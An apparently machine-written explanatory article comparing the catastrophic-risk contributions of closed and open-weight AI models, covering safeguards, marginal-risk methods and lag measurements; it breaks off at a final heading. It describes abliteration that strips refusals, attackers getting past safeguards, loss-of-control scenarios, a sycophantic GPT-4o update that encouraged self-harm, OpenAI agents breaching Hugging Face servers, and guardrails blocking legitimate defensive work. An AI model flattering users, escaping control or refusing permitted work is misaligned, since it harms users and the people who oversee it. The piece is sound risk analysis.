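# How much do closed frontier models and open-weight models each contribute to catastrophic AI risk?

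## What are closed and open-weight models, and how could either lead to a catastrophe?

Some AI developers, such as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to closed models, which they keep on computers they control. Others, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both practices carry some risk of catastrophe, from engineered pandemics to AI systems that escape human control. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which carries more.

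### Weights, and who can do what with them

A language model turns text into numbers and multiplies them, layer after layer, by other numbers called weights, or parameters, to predict what text should come next. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve these predictions, so the finished weights contain what the model has learnt. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the finished weights and a fairly short program to run them can use the model without paying that cost.

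Running a large model still takes serious equipment. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in autumn 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese business site CafeF, said that the download is about 1.56 terabytes and that the model needs a server with around eight of Nvidia's specialised graphics cards. A home computer couldn't run it, but a company, a university department or a criminal group with money could, on its own machines or on rented ones.

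A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and users send requests and receive answers without ever holding the weights. The developer can log or block these exchanges, close accounts, correct the model for all users at once, or withdraw it. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said it had banned and reported the accounts. CBS News pointed out in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic could detect this use partly because the models ran on a system it oversaw.

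Someone who downloads a model works without any of that supervision. They can run it offline, copy it, pass it on and change it. The most common way to change it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples they choose. In a cruder method, called abliteration, the user edits the model so that it stops refusing requests, good or bad. People share these modified models, so others can use them without making their own. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

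Developers protect their models at two levels. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, or leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. System-level safeguards surround the model and include classifiers (smaller programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse), monitoring, identity checks and account bans. A closed model can have both. Published weights still contain the model-level safeguards, but anyone who downloads them can try to remove those safeguards, and the developer's system-level safeguards don't cover downloaded copies. A firm that hosts an open-weight model may add its own filters, but customers can avoid them by running the same weights elsewhere. Neither level is close to fully secure, and Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers still get past safeguards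 at a high rate.

Alignment is broader than safeguards. An aligned system pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. Bengio and colleagues noted in defining misalignment that whose intentions count depends on the context. This matters for catastrophic risk because a downloaded model that someone has retrained to help with a weapon may do exactly what that person wants, in which case the danger comes from the user. A model that pursues harmful goals against everyone's wishes is dangerous no matter who runs it, and its refusal to discuss nerve agents would reveal little about whether it has such goals.

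### Degrees of access

Several levels of access lie between a model that no outsider can reach and one that anyone can copy. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels. The list below merges these into six and gives vetted partners their own level.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
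| Vetted partners | Test or use the model under agreed conditions | Who gets in, and all use | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) in its first phase |
| Public app or programming interface | Send requests and receive answers | Records, filters, bans, updates, withdrawal | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Interface with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's servers | The same | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Published weights | Run, modify and copy the model | Licence terms | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 (Meta) |
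| Published weights, data and code | Also study how the developer trained it | Licence terms, if any | BLOOM (BigScience) |

The top four rows all count as closed. The top row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a laboratory may use a model for its own research before anyone outside has tried it.

Only the bottom row comes close to what programmers mean by open source, which is the right to inspect, change and redistribute the source code. Most AI models called open source come without their training data or training code, so outsiders cannot rebuild them from scratch. This looser usage is common. The Chinese state newspaper People's Daily wrote in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights. Licences often add conditions too. The download page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese company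 Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), lists the company's own licence. According to the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it, in *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), certain businesses that sell access to the model must pass a safety review by Z.ai once their revenue exceeds a set amount.

Such licence terms restrain companies that worry about lawsuits and their reputations, but they do much less to restrain anyone else. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. The risk therefore depends more on whether the weights are available than on the terms of the licence.

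A developer can also move a model down the table in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines that the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, describes the release. Z.ai cited the model's potential for misuse and let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The whole delay was about two weeks.

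### Why release is a one-way step

A company can publish a closed model later, but it can't take back a model it has already published. Özcan and colleagues describe this as having "no undo button". Hugging Face and similar sites can delete a file, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it still has it and can post it elsewhere. The developer of a closed model can also fix a flaw for every user overnight, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only offer a corrected version and hope that people adopt it.

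This gives a developer who is unsure what a model can do a reason to wait, but not a decisive one. Waiting deprives researchers, small firms and defenders of weights they would have used, and it achieves very little if a competitor has already published an equally capable model. A closed model also may not stay closed. Thieves or insiders could take its weights, and they would then have a stronger model than any developer had chosen to publish. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

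### Who publishes what at the end of 2026

The leading American laboratories keep their strongest models closed, though most of them have released weaker ones with open weights. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. Meta and Google DeepMind also have open-weight models. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. An Amazon vice president said the company had seen a gap in the market because no American company of its reputation was offering such a model (Khaleej Times, *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch*, 2026).

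Chinese companies dominate open-weight AI. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, called it the largest open-weight model to date. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most widely adapted, with more than 170,000 derivatives, and Alibaba added another model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December. DeepSeek has published weights since well before its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November but is late. VOA reported in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that new American limits on using overseas data centres could push it into 2027.

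Even these companies often keep their newest models closed at first. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own service from 23 October until it released the weights on 4 November. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, launched its M4 model on 3 December with a price list and a plan to publish the weights later, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. Hugging Face estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by two to five months on some tests, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

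### What counts as a catastrophe

Risk usually means how likely a harm is combined with how bad it would be. Researchers set very different thresholds for "catastrophic". In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters, defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. OpenAI set a far lower threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

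The choice of bar affects the answer, because a chemical attack or a long power cut could pass the lower bar but could hardly reach the higher one, while a contagious engineered virus might pass both. The lower bar is more practical for comparing closed and open-weight models, since nearly all existing tests concern events of that size or smaller. A seizure of power belongs on the list because it might be permanent, but neither bar suits it, since it could kill few people and still leave a population with no way to remove its rulers.

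Developers have worried about biological attack longer than any other route to catastrophe. An attacker has to obtain a pathogen, grow it and spread it, and most people who might want to do this lack the training. A capable model could supply some of the missing expertise. Several companies added safeguards to the models they launched in 2025 because, after running their own tests, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. An attacker might get that help from a closed model by bypassing its filters, or from an open-weight model by removing its tendency to refuse.

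A cyberattack could become catastrophic by shutting down electricity, hospitals or payments across a region. Models contribute by finding flaws in software, writing code to exploit them and running many attempts at once. They are already good at finding flaws. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, though no independent party has confirmed the figure. The software's owners could use the same skill to fix it.

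Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. This could happen without anyone acting maliciously. It could begin inside a laboratory that gives its strongest model broad permissions, or with an open-weight model that somebody runs without oversight. It could also happen more slowly, if people handed over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their guidelines because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Half of their partnership publishes open-weight models, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

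In a seizure of power, a small group uses AI to take over one or more states by illegitimate means. The group might be the leadership of an AI company, a faction in government or a circle of army officers. Past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal has often stopped a coup. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check. Closed models concentrate the most capable systems in a few hands, which is why Xinhua accuses Western companies of creating an oligopoly. Open weights spread the capability more widely, including to groups that would abuse it.

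### The chain from a model to a catastrophe

Each of these routes to catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together. A model must be able to do the harmful task, or a crucial part of it. Someone must have access to that model and intend to cause harm. The safeguards must fail, and society's defences must be too weak to prevent or contain the result. In a loss of control, the AI system itself takes the place of the ill-intentioned person. The probabilities of these conditions roughly multiply, so if any one of them is very unlikely, a catastrophe is too.

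Tse and colleagues use a similar scheme with four parts: the model's capability, the sources of threat, the environment in which people deploy the model, and the resilience of the surrounding society. They consider a release unacceptable when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be safe to release in one year and unsafe in another.

Publishing weights changes several of these conditions at once. The relevant capability becomes the most that a skilled team could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, rather than what the model does as released. Anyone with the hardware can use the model, and the developer cannot choose who does. Most individuals lack the hardware to run or retrain the largest models at home. But Tse and colleagues warn that one professional team could remove the safeguards and post the result, which less skilled people could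 then use without modifying it.

Society's defences are the part of the chain that open weights could strengthen. They include screening DNA orders, fixing vulnerable software and planning how to respond to incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate, because the guardrails on advanced closed models had misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that month that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied a few days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Tse and colleagues think the balance depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

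## What does it mean to say that one kind of model contributes more risk?

A kind of model, whether open-weight or closed, contributes to a risk to the extent that the risk is higher than it would be without that kind of model. The size of the contribution depends on what people would use instead. When a terrorist group plans an attack with a downloaded model, the model adds very little risk if the group could have found the same instructions with a search engine, but a lot if nothing else would have helped.

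Researchers distinguish absolute risk, which is the total at a given time, from marginal risk, which is the part that a model or a release adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that marginal risk is easier to measure. Catastrophes are so rare that nobody has good data on how likely they are, but a researcher can give two models the same test and compare the scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was a high-level consensus by January 2025 that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

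### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

The method that later work often starts from comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Its 25 authors work mostly at universities and non-profits, though a few were at companies with a stake in open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They define the marginal risk of open-weight models as the amount by which these models increase society's risk from deliberate misuse, beyond what closed models or older technologies already make possible. An analyst estimates it in six steps. One of their own examples is the use of AI to search software for security flaws:

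1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
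3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations put several layers of security around important systems, and many companies pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add something. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated this work with an open-weight model. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably catch such use, because people search for flaws for legitimate reasons too.
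5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new. Defenders can run the same models, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep having better tools and will invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence won't change dramatically as models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no skill could then run the result on a laptop or phone. The images had already harmed people, and the available defences were weak. Open weights gave users the same freedom to modify the model in both cases, but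 the cases differed in how much older tools could already do and how well anyone could defend against the new ones.

The conclusion about security flaws dates from February 2024. If Z.ai's unconfirmed figures for GLM-5.3 are even roughly right, models have since become much better at finding such flaws, and an analyst today would have to redo at least steps four to six.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The studies on biological weapons and cyberattacks, the misuses closest to catastrophe, neither described the existing risk nor gave evidence of marginal risk. The biological study had shown that an open-weight model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but that information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues said that these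 studies could not, on their own, show that open-weight models had increased the danger, though they didn't say the studies were wrong. The missing evidence also didn't show that the models were safe.

The method has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It gives no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks, doesn't count what society loses when a developer decides not to release, and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also leave out scenarios in which AI systems take over, and it is hard to see how the method would handle them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts each estimate from the risk in a world without language models, using historical rates and past incidents, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Without AI there is no risk of losing control of AI, so all of that risk counts as marginal risk.

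### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. Suppose that a new open-weight model enables 7 in 100 untrained people to complete a dangerous laboratory task. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What people would otherwise use | Successes per 100 people | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| The open internet | 2 | 5 more |
| A closed model with its safeguards on | 3 | 4 more |
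| The best existing open-weight model | 6 | 1 more |
| A closed model with its safeguards off | 9 | 2 fewer |

The internet is the right baseline for measuring how much AI has changed what an amateur can do, but comparing a new model with the internet also attributes to it any help that older models already provided. For a developer deciding whether to publish a model, existing open-weight models are a more useful baseline, because comparing with them shows what the release would change.

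The most direct baseline for comparing the two practices is a closed model with its safeguards on, since customers get that version. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safer, and want analysts to examine how well the safeguards work. Testing a model on launch day also doesn't account for what the developer can do afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could not have done for copies on other people's computers.

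A closed model with its safeguards off represents what a determined attacker might get by defeating them. If attackers can do this routinely, an equally capable open-weight model gives them little new. OpenAI used this baseline before releasing gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. The paper concluded that the marginal risk of release was small. If the tests had used the o3 available to customers, with its refusals in place, gpt-oss would presumably have looked worse on biology.

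Some developers use their competitors as the baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did this explicitly or implicitly in their safety policies as of October 2025. OpenAI's policy, for instance, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

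Open-weight models can also add risk indirectly, because a dangerous one with weak protections could be used to justify weakening the protections on closed models. Williams and colleagues say the total risk from misuse would then stay the same only if attackers knew about the less protected model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths. They are even more doubtful that the risk from loss of control would stay the same, because if one poorly controlled system has a 1% chance of escaping, adding a second one like it roughly doubles the chance that some system escapes.

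### How small increases add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose ten releases each raise the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 5% of its level just before the release. Each increase looks minor, but together they raise the risk by about 63%. Five more such releases would bring it to more than double the original level.

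The same percentage increase can also mean very different amounts of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks, and recommends stating increases in absolute terms. If a rule lets each release raise risk by 5%, the permitted increase also grows with each release. Starting from a yearly risk of 1%, the first release adds 0.05 percentage points and the tenth adds nearly 0.08.

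Developers can also get around the rule easily. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that a developer whose next model would fail the test can pass by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed. It adds that the limit applies to each developer separately, so ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month together raise it by about 10%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes approving each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one as a slippery slope.

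People who rely on marginal risk have largely accepted this objection. Wallace and colleagues argued that the marginal risk of gpt-oss was small, but they also wrote that developers should consider absolute risk. Otherwise, a series of open releases could gradually reach dangerous levels of capability without any single release standing out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning.

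The 63% is an illustration, though, and the real figure could be much lower. The calculation assumes that every release adds some risk and that nothing lowers the risk between releases. Many open-weight models only match what people can already download. Defenders may also fix software or improve the screening of DNA orders faster than new models arrive, which is why Kapoor and colleagues include defences in their fifth step. The objection does show that a series of approvals, each based on the last, gives no assurance about the total risk.

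One remedy is to use a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates "pre-AI" baselines, such as the technology of 2023, from "post-AI" baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about which they meant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers were still inconsistent in April 2026, and that some were comparing their models with human performance instead.

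A fixed baseline would show how much risk has increased in total, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular model should be released. An eleventh model that only matched the tenth would look as dangerous as all the earlier models together, even though withholding it would protect almost nobody. A government needs the fixed baseline to decide how much total risk to tolerate, and the current baseline to see what stopping a particular release would achieve.

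### Dividing a risk that two kinds of model share

Even with an agreed baseline, there may be no single answer to how much of the risk is due to closed models and how much to open-weight ones. The trouble is that each can make the other more dangerous. Developers of open-weight models can train them on the outputs of closed ones, a technique called distillation, and an attacker can use both kinds for different parts of a plan. Here is an invented example:

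| Which models exist | Yearly risk of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% |
| Closed only | 0.3% |
| Open-weight only | 0.2% |
| Both | 1.0% |

If a government in this example ended open release and left closed models alone, the risk would fall by 0.7 percentage points, from 1.0% to 0.3%. If it ended closed models and left open-weight ones alone, the risk would fall by 0.8 points, to 0.2%. These reductions can't be added to get the two kinds' combined contribution, because they sum to 1.5 points and the risk with both kinds is only 0.9 points higher than the risk with neither.

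Closed models alone add 0.2 points of risk, and open-weight models alone add 0.1. The other 0.6 points arise only when both exist, so removing either kind removes all 0.6. Adding the reductions from removing each kind therefore counts those 0.6 points twice.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, produces shares that do add up. It averages what each kind of model adds to the risk when it comes first and when it comes second. Open-weight models add 0.1 points if they come first and 0.7 if they come second, so their share is 0.4. Closed models add 0.2 or 0.8, so their share is 0.5. The shares sum to 0.9, and the rule in effect splits the shared 0.6 points equally.

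No experiment could show that an equal split is the true one. Two people could agree on every number in the table, yet one might assign all 0.6 points to the closed laboratories because open-weight developers were copying their work, while the other might assign them all to the open-weight developers because they took the step that nobody could reverse. The Shapley value also depends on how one counts the parties. If there were two groups of open-weight developers, one Chinese and one American, and either group alone would have the full effect of both, the same rule would give closed models 0.6 points and each open-weight group 0.15, even though the risks in the table would be unchanged.

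Each figure is still useful for a particular question:

| Figure (percentage points) | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | How much would ending open release save if closed models stayed? |
| 0.8 | How much would ending closed models save if open-weight models stayed? |
| 0.1 for open-weight, 0.2 for closed | How much would allowing one kind add if the other didn't exist? |
| 0.9 | How much would ending both save? |
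| 0.4 for open-weight, 0.5 for closed | How could the two sides share a cost, such as a compensation fund? |

In practice, a ban on open release would reduce risk by less than the first figure, because people would keep the weights they had already downloaded. If only one developer stopped publishing weights and others continued, the reduction would be smaller still.

Risks can also overlap, so that removing any one cause prevents very little harm. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. The worker would have fallen ill without any one of the mines, so judged by marginal risk, none of them did any harm, though courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Meta's 2025 safety policy had a similar problem. It treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without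 that particular model, so two equally dangerous models could both avoid that classification because either could enable the catastrophe without the other.

A commenter on the LessWrong post worked out an extreme case. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having aligned it by then. The outcome depends on whichever developer succeeds first. The chance of disaster is about 89% with three developers and about 86% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

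Closed and open-weight models probably increase each other's risk in some ways and duplicate it in others. If open-weight developers depend on closed models for their progress, removing closed models would also slow open-weight progress and so reduce risk a lot. But removing only one kind would reduce risk little if an attacker could get the same help from the other.

### Setting stricter limits for open release

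Tse and colleagues' 2026 guidelines for Concordia AI and Z.ai treat marginal risk as one consideration among several. They take their basic limits from a companion framework for all advanced models, in which red lines mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines are early warnings that a developer needs stronger precautions. Tse and colleagues then weigh four factors together to decide how much margin of safety an open release needs: the deployment environment, the threat source (which can be an attacker, a careless operator or a misaligned model), the enabling capability, and how much harm society can absorb.

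Tse and colleagues mainly conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. A closed developer's filters and account checks reduce some of the risk, provided the company is well run. Published weights lack these protections and become available at once to everyone from ordinary users to groups with the resources of an AI developer. A model's biological capabilities could therefore be tolerable behind a monitored interface but too dangerous for open release. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the capability limits might rise over time if the open-weight community becomes good at spotting threats.

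The assessment places a model in one of three zones. Developers can publish a green model in full, but only if the risk would stay acceptable after someone maliciously modified it. A yellow model needs a staged or restricted release, such as access for vetted researchers while the developer considers whether to publish the weights. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release. If the danger becomes clear only after publication, the response depends on hosting sites and society's other defences.

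This approach handles accumulation better than a comparison with the latest model does, because a competitor's release doesn't by itself increase what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether growing capabilities have changed what they can safely release. But the guidelines contain no formula for combining the four judgements, and developers assess their own models, so two companies could put the same model in different zones.

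Marginal risk still determines how closely a developer examines a model. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing and outside audits for an open release that surpasses the best closed models, standard evaluations for one that matches them, and lighter checks for one well below. As closed models improve, a model that would have needed a full audit one year could qualify for lighter checks the next, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The red lines should still prevent its release if it is too dangerous, but lighter checks are more likely to miss the danger.

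## How far behind the closed frontier are open-weight models?

In tests from 2026, the best open-weight models usually performed about as well as the best closed models had four to eight months earlier. After a closed model gains a dangerous ability, society therefore has roughly that long to prepare before someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability.

Published estimates of the gap range from about three to ten months. Some of this variation is real, since open-weight models are closer to the frontier on some skills than on others. The rest comes from differences in how researchers test the models and measure the gap.

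### Turning test scores into months

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open-weight model's lag as the time between the first closed model to score at least as well and the open-weight model's release. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 in June 2026 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, had a lag of 3.4 months behind OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and this measure does not predict when an open-weight model would reach that score.

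A single test can mislead, so researchers combine many. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

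CAISI estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the models' test results. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Because every task has its own difficulty, CAISI can compare models that didn't all take the same tests.

The formula also implies that the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). Raising a model's capability by a fixed amount therefore multiplies its odds on every task by the same factor. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. CAISI put the lag at eight months because it judged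 V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the lag differently and found that it averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on Epoch AI's own index and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat that earlier model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag was six months.

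How the lag is counted can affect the estimate more than the scores do. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 20, 2026) scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind if the lag is counted from GPT-5's release, but five months behind if it is counted from the day before Gemini 3 Pro's release. Epoch AI's allowance for near-ties can shorten the lag further. Conventions like these could explain much of the difference between CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's of four.

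### What the measurements show

Researchers have measured cyberattack skills better than any others that could lead to a catastrophe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It used 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others meant for specialists with more than ten years' experience. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open-weight, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

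AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. From the short tasks and the ranges together, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of models from 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

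Kimi K3 arrived soon afterwards and got further. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the same attack on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, against an average of 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. The leading American models reached the top level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

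Z.ai's GLM-5.3 then closed part of this gap within weeks. By Z.ai's account, which nobody had verified at the time, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in August, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 (CNA, *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*). When Anthropic later ran the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April, produced 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That would put GLM-5.3 about four months behind on this one test. Both companies had a reason to make GLM-5.3 look strong, though for opposite purposes, since Anthropic sells closed models and Z.ai publishes open-weight ones.

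In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) cited a less favorable figure from an Epoch AI report, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article also named cybersecurity as an area where Chinese models were falling short.

The research group Lyptus measures attacks by how long they would take a human. It found that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, The Decoder reported. Lyptus also found that the length of attack the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open-weight models could complete attacks about half as long as closed models could.

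*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, measured the lag in general capability using 17 benchmarks. For each one, it recorded when a closed model first passed a given score and when an open-weight model first did. DeepSeek R1, for example, passed several scores in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed 4.3 months earlier. By 2026 the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not freely available.

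Almost no measurements of this kind exist for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an estimate from the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks.

The months for GLM-5.2 in the table's two CAISI rows are based on the release dates of the closed models that CAISI matched it with.

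| Date | Source | Domain | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months | Average over the period |
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Cyber | 6 to 10 months | Internal tests |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Daily average |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | General | 4 to 6 months (public tests), 8 to 10 (private) | Dates of passing the same score |
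| 2026 | Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cyber | 5.7 months | Length of attack completed |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General | 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General | 3.4 months | GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) | General | About 6 months | GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months | GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 |
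| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | Short tasks and simulated attacks |
| July 2026 | UK AISI / CAISI | Cyber | Not given in months | Kimi K3 at step 17 of 32, best closed models at 28.5 |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 compared with Opus 5.5 |

### Why the estimates disagree

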